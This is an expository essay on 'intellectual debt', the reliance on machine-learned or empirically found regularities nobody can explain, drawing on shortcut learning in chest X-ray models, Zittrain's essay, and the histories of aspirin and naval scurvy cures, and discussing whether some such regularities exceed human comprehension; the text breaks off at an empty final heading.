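# Intellectual debt: relying on machine-found regularities that nobody understands, and telling their errors from unknown principles

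## How a learning algorithm finds relations that nobody told it to look for

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which an automatic procedure works out a rule from examples that people supply. Suppose a hospital uses such a program to read chest X-rays, and the program flags a scan as diseased when a specialist sees nothing wrong with it. The program may have made a mistake, or it may have responded to a real sign of disease that no radiologist has ever described. Neither the specialist nor the program's makers can tell which. If the hospital acts on the flag anyway, it takes on some intellectual debt, the gap left when people use an answer before anyone knows why it works.

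The way people build such a program can leave them unable to explain what it does.

### Training and testing

In older styles of programming, someone who wanted a computer to recognise pneumonia had to write down what pneumonia looks like. In machine learning, engineers instead collect scans and label each with the answer the program should give. The program, called a model, is a long formula full of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares the weights to knobs that set how inputs turn into outputs. In a neural network, a very widely used kind of model, the formula is arranged in layers, and each layer does simple arithmetic on the results of the one before. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) credits the success of networks with many layers to the way each layer combines the previous layer's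 results into something more abstract.

To train the model, the computer runs a small batch of scans through the formula and gets a score for each. A loss function then compares the scores with the labels and returns a single measure of the error, called the loss. Say the label is 1, for pneumonia, and the model's score is 0.30. If the loss is the squared difference, it is 0.49. The computer uses calculus to find which direction to shift each weight to lower the loss. It shifts all the weights slightly, which raises the score to 0.32 and lowers the loss to about 0.46, and then moves on to the next batch. It repeats these steps until the average loss stops falling.

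A low loss on the training scans proves little, because a formula with enough weights can fit its examples one by one and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. To detect it, engineers hold back some of the labelled scans and test the finished model on them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 70% of their patients for training, 10% for tuning the set-up and 20% for the test. The test cases must play no part in building the model. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026), a review of work that extracts measurements from medical scans, describes a common mistake in which researchers select their measurements using the whole dataset before splitting it. The test cases have then already influenced the model, so the result looks better than it should.

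A model generalises when it gives correct answers on examples it did not train on. Neural networks do this well even though they often have far more parameters than training examples, which would be expected to cause overfitting. The networks in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), for instance, have over 10 million parameters and trained on 50 thousand or 1.2 million images. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) finds little consensus, in computer science or elsewhere, on why neural networks generalise so well, so the learning method itself has no agreed explanation.

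### Any property that predicts

Nobody tells the computer what a lung is during training. The loss depends only on the scores and the labels, so any property of the image that helps predict the label will help lower the loss.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this formally. A feature, in their definition, is any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. How furry the animal in a photograph looks could be one, and so could some faint pattern of pixels for which no language has a word. Let the label *y* be +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy, and scale *f* so that it averages zero with a variance of one. The usefulness of the feature is then the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over all the cases. It is high when *f* tends to be positive on diseased scans and negative on healthy ones. In this framework usefulness is the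 only thing that distinguishes one feature from another during ordinary training. Whether a person could see the feature, or name it, does not enter the calculation. (Programmers also use "feature" more narrowly, for an input variable that somebody has chosen, such as the number of bedrooms in a model of house prices. A network that reads images computes its own features, and nobody draws up the list.)

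Whether a network uses a feature depends on how easy it is to extract from the input as well as how well it predicts the label, and neither depends on whether people understand the feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) tests models on artificial datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other easier to extract. Simple linear models were relatively unbiased between the two, but adding a single intermediate layer made the model rely too heavily on the easier, less predictive feature.

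### Two hospitals

In an invented example, Hospital A has 1,000 chest scans, 500 of them from patients with a certain lung disease. A hazy patch appears on 450 of the diseased scans and 50 of the healthy ones. A small metal marker, which technicians on the ward for severe cases leave in the frame, appears on the same number of each. Both features have a usefulness of 0.8 by the measure of Ilyas and colleagues.

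Hospital B also has 1,000 scans, half of them diseased, and the haze is distributed as before. But its technicians use the marker on every second patient, sick or not, so it appears on 250 diseased scans and 250 healthy ones and doesn't help tell them apart.

| What the model responds to | Correct at hospital A | Correct at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| The hazy patch | 90% | 90% |
| The metal marker | 90% | 50% |
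| Both equally, with a coin toss when they disagree | 90% | 70% |

A test on held-out scans from hospital A can't reliably tell these models apart, however many scans it includes, because those scans come from the same wards and technicians as the training scans. Problems begin with a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes there is no such difference. Bengio and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and note that even the best systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory.

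Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a toy network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location, or over the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that passes the held-out test but fails when conditions change, whereas an overfitted rule fails even the held-out test.

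Zech and colleagues found something close to the invented example in real hospitals. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and used scans from Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They measured performance by AUC, roughly the chance that a model scores a random diseased scan above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 in Indiana. A good part of the 0.931 plausibly came from telling the hospitals apart.

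A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from both places. This proves that the information is in the images, but not that the pneumonia model used it. The researchers tested that more directly by assembling groups of patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance on the combined data improved, but the gain did not carry over to scans from Indiana.

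Performance fell significantly in three of five comparisons between inside and outside data, but the networks trained at a single hospital held up in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, however, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. According to the 2026 review, outside tests of any kind are still too rare in radiomics, and reported performance often declines when researchers do run them.

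### Correlation and cause

The metal marker is correlated with the disease at hospital A, meaning that the two tend to occur together, but it does not cause the disease. The hazy patch does not cause the disease either, but the disease causes the patch through its effect on lung tissue, and that effect is much the same in both hospitals. The marker's link to the disease depends on technicians' habits, which differ between the hospitals.

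Chest drains are a real example of a correlation that human habits create. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung, so scans that show a drain very often show a pneumothorax too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network's AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The patients without drains include those nobody has treated yet, for whom a warning would be most useful.

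A relation can be useful without being causal. A falling barometer does not cause the storm, but sailors did well to heed it. Prediction requires a regularity, a stable relation between observable things, whether or not anyone can explain it. Knowing the cause helps because it gives us reason to expect that the relation will hold, or fail, in the next hospital.

### Why the weights do not give a reason

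Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, distinguish the training procedure from the trained model. The procedure is understood well enough that students write their own versions of it in a first course. The trained model's weights are stored in a file that anyone can inspect, but there are too many for anyone to take in as a whole. At one weight per second, a network with 10 million of them would take about 116 days to read.

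Even reading every weight would not help much, for two reasons that Zednik (2019) gives in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The weights interact, so the effect of any one depends on the values of many others. Networks also often come to represent abstract properties of their inputs that do not correspond to individual weights. A reader who finished the file would have a complete description of the calculation but might still not know whether it relied on the haze or the marker.

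This condition is called opacity, which means that a person does not know, or cannot follow, the relevant steps of a process. Zednik takes the idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined it relative to a particular person at a particular time. A model may be opaque to the radiologist but less so to an engineer with the right tools. Humphreys also allowed for a stronger case, in which the person could not learn the steps at all. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that the features a network constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

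Opacity is a matter of degree, though, and tools can reduce it. A common one is a heat map of the regions of an image that most affected an output. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), heat maps showed that one network concentrated on the upper right lung when detecting pneumothorax. This focus suited the patients in its training collection but failed on those in another. A second network, whose heat maps were more spread out, transferred better. Heat maps still leave open to interpretation what a model computed from the regions they highlight.

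### Three questions about one output

Arguments about machine predictions tend to conflate whether a prediction is correct, how the model reached it, and what facts about the world make it correct. Answering one of these questions may leave the others open.

Correctness requires a standard, usually called ground truth, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as "Reality". In practice, engineers use labels, which can differ from reality. For the Mount Sinai scans, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 radiology reports by hand, used them to build a program that recognised mentions of pneumonia, and let that program label the rest. The ground truth was therefore a computer's interpretation of what a radiologist had written about an image. If the label on a disputed scan is just the specialist's opinion, a program that reads the scan and disagrees is wrong by definition, and the test can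 never reveal a case in which it detected something the specialist missed.

Knowing how a model reached its output is different from knowing why the output is correct. Suppose the network trained on both hospitals correctly reports pneumonia in a Mount Sinai patient, largely because the image carries traces of Mount Sinai. Someone with good tools might discover that the network relied on those traces. But the report is correct because the patient's lungs are infected, and the infection played little part in the calculation. Researchers might also establish that a model responds to a faint texture at the edge of the lung, and that this texture precedes the disease in hospital after hospital, without anyone knowing why the two are linked.

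Which question matters most depends on who is asking. Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. The engineers who maintain it need to know which internal quantities to adjust, while an examiner has to establish whether it complies with privacy and discrimination law. A patient with a flagged scan mostly wants to know whether the flag is correct. If a biopsy later finds a tumour, the flag was correct for this patient. It would take further tests to find out whether the model responded to the tumour or to a marker in the frame. If it responded to the tumour, someone would still have to work out which effect of the tumour on the X-ray radiologists have been missing.

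## What intellectual debt is, and how far the comparison with debt holds

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, coined the term "intellectual debt" in July 2019. He used it in an essay, *Intellectual Debt* (2019), in a version for The New Yorker, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), and in a 2022 book chapter. Critics of artificial intelligence were then mostly concerned with bias, mistakes and misuse. Zittrain was also concerned about the consequences of relying on correct answers that nobody can explain.

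### Answers first, explanations later

Zittrain's chapter *Intellectual Debt* begins with medicines. Modafinil keeps people awake, and doctors prescribe it widely, but its package insert lists the mechanism as unknown. This can happen because drug companies have long worked by trial and error. They may give a new substance to mice, for instance, and then test it in people if the mice improve without obvious harm. A drug can pass every trial that regulators require without anyone learning how it works. The explanation comes later or not at all, and relying on the drug in the meantime is a form of intellectual debt.

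Intellectual debt therefore arises only when people use an answer that nobody can explain. A patient who takes a pill without knowing any pharmacology adds nothing to the debt if a pharmacologist somewhere understands how the pill works. An unexplained result that nobody relies on is an open question. Zittrain sometimes describes the debt as a lack of effort, and writes that it builds up when people accept answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them". But people who try and fail to find a theory can't predict any better when the answer will stop working, so the lack of an explanation matters more than whether anyone looked for one.

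Zittrain argues that machine learning, like drug discovery, produces answers that work without a theory to explain them. But machine learning can do so in any field with enough data.

Zittrain's example of a debt that took a century to repay is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 and which, according to his chapter, nobody explained until 1995. The second date is misleading. It comes from a campus news item, the University of Chicago Chronicle's *How aspirin works* (1995), according to which the drug's workings had been a mystery until then. But scientists already knew which enzyme aspirin acts on, as the University of Chicago Magazine (1995) reported two months later. According to Proteopedia's *Aspirin effects on COX aka PGHS*, John Vane discovered in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that trigger inflammation among other things,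 and he received a Nobel Prize for this work in 1982. Other researchers identified the enzyme that aspirin blocks in 1975.

In 1994 the Chicago team mapped the enzyme's structure and found a tunnel that the raw material for prostaglandins has to pass through. Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), in *The structural basis of aspirin activity*, then showed that aspirin splits in two and leaves one part permanently attached inside the tunnel, closing it.

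So the first substantial repayment came after 74 years rather than 98. Each discovery explained why aspirin works but left something further to explain. The later discoveries also had practical uses. The body has two forms of the enzyme, one that does routine work in nearly all cells and another that appears mainly where there is inflammation. The drugs of the time blocked both, which is why heavy users got stomach ulcers. Michael Garavito, who led the Chicago team, told the Chronicle that only four years earlier the drug industry had thought nobody could build a better aspirin, and that the differences between the two forms might now make it possible.

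### What the debt can cost

When nobody knows why a system works, nobody can predict where it will fail. Zittrain's examples come from students at MIT who set out to fool Google's image recogniser. They altered a photograph of a cat, without any visible change, so that the system labelled it guacamole, and they painted a model turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain thinks a system with a theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least make the mistakes that people make. That is a conjecture, but hidden gaps are a concern even if it is wrong. A long run of correct answers makes the gaps easier to forget, and an organisation that trusts the system may dismiss the human experts who could have checked it.

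Another danger comes from systems that affect one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that Amazon was listing two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic work on fruit-fly development, for more than a million dollars each. An excerpt from Eisen's account, *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*, gives the price of the cheaper one as $1,730,045.91 and says used copies started at $35.54. (Zittrain's chapter describes the expensive copy as a used book.) Eisen worked out the cause, and The Register (2011) quotes his explanation. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if anyone placed an order.

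Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Whenever that product is above 1, the prices grow without limit. At this rate, ten rounds would raise bordeebook's price from $2.2 million to $23.7 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

Each rule fits on one line, and each seller presumably understood its own, but nobody was responsible for the combination. Zittrain accepts that no machine learning was involved, and argues that thousands of learned models acting on one another's outputs will be much harder to predict. Similarly, he says the number of tests needed to find harmful drug interactions grows exponentially with the number of unexplained drugs. That is right if any combination might be dangerous, because each new drug then doubles the number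 of combinations. If only pairs matter, the number grows more slowly, though 100 drugs still make 4,950 pairs.

Zittrain's deepest worry is about research. Companies hold much of the data that produces useful predictions, and they may be satisfied with answers that no theory explains. If they keep those answers private, academics who would want to explain them won't see them. Public funding that rewards answers can also draw academics away from explanation. Zittrain quotes a protein researcher who complained that the best journals favour large datasets over new concepts. Zittrain was making a forecast, and *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends it to theories that AI systems generate. These might predict accurately and still be useless to scientists who want to argue about them, build on them or know when they fail. Scientists might then need AI to explain the theories as well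 as to produce them.

### A public balance sheet

Zittrain does not want people to stop using answers they can't explain, and says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. He proposes a collective balance sheet, a record of where people use unexplained answers, so that researchers can see which ones most need a theory. Nobody needs to know why a machine's odd pizza recipe tastes good, but the stakes are higher when a program recommends medical treatment.

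Trade secrets are an obstacle to such a record. Zittrain suggests that once a system reaches a certain level of public use, its owner should have to place a copy of the data and algorithms in escrow with a third party, or let academic institutions mirror them. He compares this to patent law, which makes inventors publish their methods in return for protection, and to the building plans that cities keep open to the public.

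The proposal leaves open how much use is enough, and how to protect the patients whose records are in the data. A deposited model would be the same unreadable file of weights that its owner has. Escrow would let outsiders investigate, but someone would still have to pay them.

### A cure that stopped working

In the Royal Navy's experience with scurvy, the debt fell due. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It causes bleeding gums and exhaustion, and can kill. The naval surgeon James Lind tested remedies on sailors in 1747, and citrus fruit worked best. Hektoen International recounts that in 1795 the physician Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to order a daily ration of lemon juice for every sailor. A further order in 1799 covered all ships on foreign service. According to figures quoted in the blog Idle Words (2010), the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy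 in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810.

Lemon juice may not account for all of that fall. Harrison points out in *Scurvy on sea and land* that the navy also improved its food and made other important health reforms in the same years. But the juice did work, even though nobody knew why.

People had a theory that the acid in citrus fruit cured scurvy. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, that he had cured the disease with crystals of citric acid, which he said were as powerful as fresh fruit and cost less than the juice. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so the crystals cannot have cured scurvy. Doctors were still arguing about its cause decades later. In 1847 Anderson, in *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy*, replied to a colleague who had claimed that casein, a protein in milk, could cure it.

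In the 1860s the Admiralty tried cheaper limes from a British plantation in the Caribbean. They contained about half as much vitamin C as lemons, according to the BBC's *James Lind*, though they should have worked just as well if acid was the cure. Storage and boiling destroyed some of that vitamin C. Shorter voyages and better food probably hid the weakness for a time. On the Arctic expedition of 1875–76, the crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery* took their lime juice every day and still suffered badly from scurvy.

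A doctor who had known about vitamin C would have suspected the juice, but without that knowledge people found other explanations. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* compared two polar patients who both took lime juice, only one of whom recovered quickly, and suggested that worry about his wife and children had held the other back. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in the medical journal The Hospital, asked whether the ration was a mere fetish. It described an experiment in which Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley fed monkeys tinned meat. Monkeys that ate meat from freshly opened tins stayed free of scurvy, while those that ate meat from tins left open for days developed what looked like the disease. Another group, which got the stale meat with an apple or a banana every day, also fell ill, though less severely. Jackson and Harley concluded that tainted food causes scurvy.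 The article favoured the same view but did not treat the experiment as conclusive.

The tainted-food theory had evidence behind it. Explorers and Arctic peoples who ate nothing but fresh meat did not get scurvy, which was hard to explain if the disease came from a lack of vegetables. We now know that fresh meat contains some vitamin C. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, finds that the two theories were still competing when the Antarctic expeditions began. Most doctors accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, but some did not accept it until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932. Guly cites a comparison of limes and lemons published in *The Lancet* in 1918, some fifty years after the navy had switched from lemons to limes.

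The navy had a false explanation rather than none, and it gave officials a reason to think the change of fruit was safe. If they had admitted that they did not know why lemons worked, they might have been more careful about replacing them. A trial like Lind's, comparing limes with lemons, could have exposed the mistake without any knowledge of vitamins. If officials had understood the cure, they would have had a reason to run that trial and would have known where to look when the crews fell ill. Still, this is one case, and it is memorable because it went wrong. People took aspirin for 74 years before Vane's discovery without anything comparable happening.

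### Other debts with similar names

Zittrain modelled his term on technical debt, a metaphor that software engineers took from the programmer Ward Cunningham. A team that builds something quickly and untidily saves time now but spends more time on maintenance later. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning*, warned that learned models make this debt very easy to accumulate. The risks they list include feedback loops, in which a model's outputs alter the data it later learns from, and undeclared consumers, other programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still includes both in its catalogue of kinds of debt. Tidier engineering can clear a technical debt, but it would not explain why a model's predictions hold.

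Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at Cambridge, uses Zittrain's term for something else. In his 2020 talk *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer*, he described the debt as what builds up when people deploy complex systems without thinking about how anyone will explain them. His lecture notes, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, define it as the inability to explain your own software system. Lawrence attributes this to the ordinary practice of dividing a large program into parts and giving each to a separate team, so that nobody is concerned with the whole. It can happen without machine learning. One of his examples is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which neither the Post Office nor its supplier Fujitsu could control.

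Lawrence is less worried than Zittrain about single models. He argues that engineers who know what a model is for can probe it with statistical tools, monitor its performance and retrain it when it gets worse, and that a team that fails to do so has a maintenance problem. This is a good answer to the worry that a model will become outdated without anyone noticing. It doesn't address ignorance of why something works, since doctors could have monitored aspirin's effects indefinitely without learning that prostaglandins exist.

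Three more debts appear in papers from 2026, when AI systems were writing much of the world's new software and a growing share of its research. In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) uses the term for the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed the part of a payment service that prevents duplicate charges. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes, all of which pass their tests. When customers start to see duplicate charges, she first looks at the check she designed. It works correctly, but one of the changes has altered what reaches it, so her theory of the system is out of date.

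*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar idea, cognitive debt, as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. The paper reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other sources by software practitioners, who reported that the debt can grow unnoticed even while the code works. These practitioners chose to write about the problem, so their accounts can't show how common it is.

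In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) define verification debt as the validation work still outstanding before anyone can rely on a claim. In their account, the debt begins only when someone uses the unchecked claim in a later claim or decision. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) connects verification debt with an old distinction in the philosophy of science between coming up with an idea (discovery) and showing that it is right (justification).

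The hospital's X-ray program could run up all of these debts at once.

| Debt | What is missing | In the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Technical (Sculley and colleagues) | Upkeep that fast building put off | A new scanner breaks the program, and each repair breaks something else |
| Intellectual (Zittrain) | The reason an answer holds | The flags prove correct, but nobody knows which sign of disease lies behind them |
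| Intellectual (Lawrence) | An account of the whole system | Nobody can trace how the scanner, model and booking software together sent a patient home |
| Epistemological (Ginac) | A maintainer who can explain what the system does | An AI system rewrote the code, and no engineer can say how it handles a blurred scan |
| Cognitive (Tavantzis and colleagues) | Enough understanding for the work ahead | The team cannot safely extend the program to a second disease |
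| Verification (Celik and Al-Hashimi) | Checks that should come before use | Doctors act on the flags before anyone compares them with biopsies |

One of these debts can remain after another is settled. By 1950 doctors had ample evidence that aspirin relieved pain, but they did not know how. Celik and Al-Hashimi give a mathematical example, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were still working through the result a month after its release. A computer can check such a proof against the formal statement it starts from. People still have to judge whether that statement captures the problem they meant, which is a matter of verification. They also have to judge what the result adds to their ideas about fluids, which is closer to Zittrain's debt.

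### Who lends, and at what interest

A loan needs a lender, but it is hard to identify one for intellectual debt. Zittrain says that society as a whole borrows, and that control shifts away from the borrower as it does with financial debt. That fits a hospital that has come to depend on a company's model, but not the navy, which had no lender. The Admiralty saved money on fruit, and the health of sailors in the Arctic suffered as a result. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of people who hand their reasoning over to AI, similarly treats borrowing as rational for individuals because the harm comes later and falls partly on others. In this respect, intellectual debt is more like pollution, which harms people who never agreed to it.

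Interest on money grows with time, but the burden of an unexplained answer grows mainly with the number of things that come to depend on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi make this point about unchecked claims, where every further step raises the damage an error would do and makes the original basis harder to reconstruct. Time alone can even make an explanation easier to find. Nobody could have explained aspirin in 1897, because prostaglandins were unknown, and the Chicago team spent six years developing a way to grow the crystals it needed. Insisting on an explanation first would have kept the drug from several generations of patients. The ulcers that a better-understood drug might have spared them were something like interest.

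Intellectual debt also has no fixed repayment date. In Ginac's account, it falls due when the system fails and nobody on hand can work out why. That makes it more like an insurer's liability, which may cost a great deal or nothing, than like a mortgage.

Nobody has found a good way to measure intellectual debt. Ginac defines it as a share of the system's behaviour, which requires some way of counting behaviours. Ginac also makes a testable prediction, that organisations relying more on AI will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures than similar organisations that rely on it less, but no one has yet run the study. *Cognitive Debt* represents a person's thinking skills by a single number, but acknowledges that real skills differ between domains. Zittrain's version is even harder to quantify. Vane's work in 1971 reduced the aspirin debt, but not by a measurable percentage, because the debt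 had no fixed total. A balance sheet of intellectual debt could therefore list entries, with the stakes and known checks for each, but could not add them up.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to the debt metaphor because it implies that a debt-free state is achievable. They are writing about technical debt in models that governments use, for example to prioritise legal cases. Such a model changes which cases get attention, and so changes the data it will learn from next. Cleaning up the system cannot remove that loop, because the model's purpose is to provide predictions that people act on. The objection applies at least as well to intellectual debt. Every explanation of aspirin rested on some further fact that nobody had yet explained, and there is no reason to expect the last one to be different.

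Celik and Al-Hashimi have the best reply, though they make it about their own kind of debt. They agree that science never establishes everything beyond doubt, and that trying to do so would halt research. The practical aim is to find out which gaps matter for the next important decision. At that point, which they call a decision gate, someone accountable must either close each of those gaps or openly accept it. Financial debt is similar, since many sound companies never pay off all their debts and only need to know what they owe and whether they can afford it.

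The reply saves the comparison with debt, but it assumes that people can tell beforehand which gaps matter. The Admiralty's officials could have held a formal review before switching from lemons to limes and still approved the change, because they believed they already knew why lemons worked. A review would have helped only if it had required evidence about limes themselves, whatever the theory of acids implied.

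## Why some machine-found regularities may exceed human comprehension

In 1950 nobody understood why aspirin relieved pain, but people eventually found out. Some writers on machine learning think computers find some regularities that nobody could ever understand. If they are right, some intellectual debt will be permanent.

The claim that nobody understands a regularity is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that nobody could, because the evidence for either usually starts with a failure to explain something. The stronger claim also depends on what "could" means. One person with a pencil might fail to understand a regularity that a research community could understand with computers and a century of work. Understanding a regularity also takes more than reading its formula, since someone who understands it can explain why it holds, say when it would fail and contest claims about it.

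The four arguments for the stronger claim concern the size of a relation, the opacity of the calculation that found it, the concepts needed to state it, and whether a theory of it exists.

### Relations with no short statement

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a person determine whether a disease develops. A table covering every combination has 1,024 rows. If the disease develops exactly when at least six of the ten answers are yes, that rule can replace the table. But if the outcomes follow no pattern, as if someone had tossed a coin for each row, the data are incompressible, which means any fully accurate description will be about as long as the table.

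Most possible tables can be compressed very little or not at all. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no code can shorten all eight. By the same reasoning, no code can shorten more than one in 512 of the possible 1,024-row tables by ten or more digits. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) applies this result to AI. He treats an explanation as a compressed version of the calculation behind a decision, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the calculation.

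The counting argument proves that incompressible tables exist, but a learning algorithm could not discover the relation in such a table. A model trained on 700 rows of the coin-toss table would do no better than guessing on the other 324. So when a model predicts new cases, the relation it has found must have a shorter description than a full table of cases.

Even a compact description of a regularity may be too long for people to understand. If 5,000 factors each raise or lower a risk slightly, a table of every combination would have more rows than there are atoms in the universe. A list of 5,000 weights is much shorter, but nobody could keep it in mind. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle about seven things at once. If the factors also modify one another's effects, there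 are about 12.5 million pairs to consider. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds that learned models often lack the smoothness that makes a formula easy to follow, so their outputs can jump or change direction unexpectedly.

People can often understand a relation without keeping every factor in mind, though this argument assumes they can't. A bottle of gas contains more molecules than anyone could list, but the link between its temperature and its pressure can be written in one line because the details average out. Similarly, someone could understand that thousands of small, independent effects add up to a risk, and look up any one of them when it mattered. The objection is much weaker when the details don't average out and particular combinations matter. For instance, a proof of 17 million lines may have no summary that lets people understand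 it without the details.

### Accurate or usable

Yampolskiy also argues that a full explanation of a network's decision can be too long to use, and that shortening it makes it inaccurate. For example, if a bank's neural network uses 100 facts about each mortgage applicant, giving a rejected applicant all 100 facts and the network's weights tells them nothing useful. If the bank names only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also counted and might have changed the result. Rewriting the network as a giant tree of "if" statements would not help, because people could read the tree but still not understand it.

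Rudin accepts part of this. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler account of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. But Rudin also notes that a large model can still have a short, exact explanation for each decision. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path can have 1,024 endpoints, but each applicant answers only ten questions, and those answers are the complete reason for the result.

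Yampolskiy anticipates this kind of reply and says that a system limited to decisions it can explain will sometimes miss the best one. Finding out whether and how often that happens in practice requires experiments.

The dilemma also requires an explanation to be 100% accurate, which is a very high standard. Lazar argues that whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience wants to do with it. A road map leaves out nearly everything about a landscape, but drivers can still use it to find their way. The mortgage explanation is inadequate if the missing 98 facts would have changed the result, but not merely because it leaves them out.

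### Steps that nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys defined opacity as relative to a person and a time, so a process that is opaque now may become clear later. In 2009, writing about computer simulations, he called a process essentially opaque if a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant steps. A regularity that nobody could understand would have to be opaque in this stronger sense.

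In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro calls the ordinary kind of opacity weak. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) uses a more practical version, in which the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time. A network with 10 million weights is opaque in this sense to a doctor with a patient waiting, even if scholars might work out the steps later.

This argument holds that the calculation inside a large network is essentially opaque to humans, so the regularity it captures is beyond them too. But the calculation may not be essentially opaque, because people are by nature tool users. If tools could group millions of weights into a few hundred meaningful parts, people might learn every step that matters without reading every weight.

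People may be able to understand a regularity even if they can't follow the computations of the model that found it. A network might use millions of weights to capture the fact that older patients are at greater risk. Beisbart (2021) reports that philosophers often call computer simulations opaque. Yet many simulations run on equations that scientists wrote and understand. A meteorologist can't follow the billions of steps in a weather forecast but can still explain why a storm formed.

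### Concepts without a name

Training favours any property that predicts the label, so a network's categories need not match human words. A regularity that can be stated briefly in the network's categories might therefore have no short statement in human language. Philosophers such as Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine had long asked why some categories seem natural and others don't.

That would put it beyond people only if they could not learn the missing concepts, and people often learn new ones. The navy gave sailors lemon juice before anyone had the concept of a vitamin. People can also learn a category from examples before it has a name. Rudin describes networks that classify a photograph of a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of earlier photographs. Anyone can see from the matched parts what the network treats as similar. These networks were about as accurate as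 the opaque ones they came from, a result that the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats. But birds are an easy case because people had already sorted them into species. Researchers have also begun teaching people concepts that machines found first.

Yampolskiy thinks some concepts are too hard for humans to understand. He predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure the difficulty of ideas, so the threshold has no clear meaning. He also compares our position to that of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and gets a simplified answer. That child will understand the full answer in a few years, so the example does not show a permanent limit.

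A better argument in the same paper comes from the theory of computation, where simple kinds of machine cannot recognise some patterns that more powerful kinds can. In principle, a person with unlimited paper and time can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Yampolskiy replies, citing other work, that human calculation is far more restricted in practice. But those restrictions are largely limits of memory and time, so the argument from unfamiliar concepts becomes another version of the argument from size.

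### Regularities with no theory behind them

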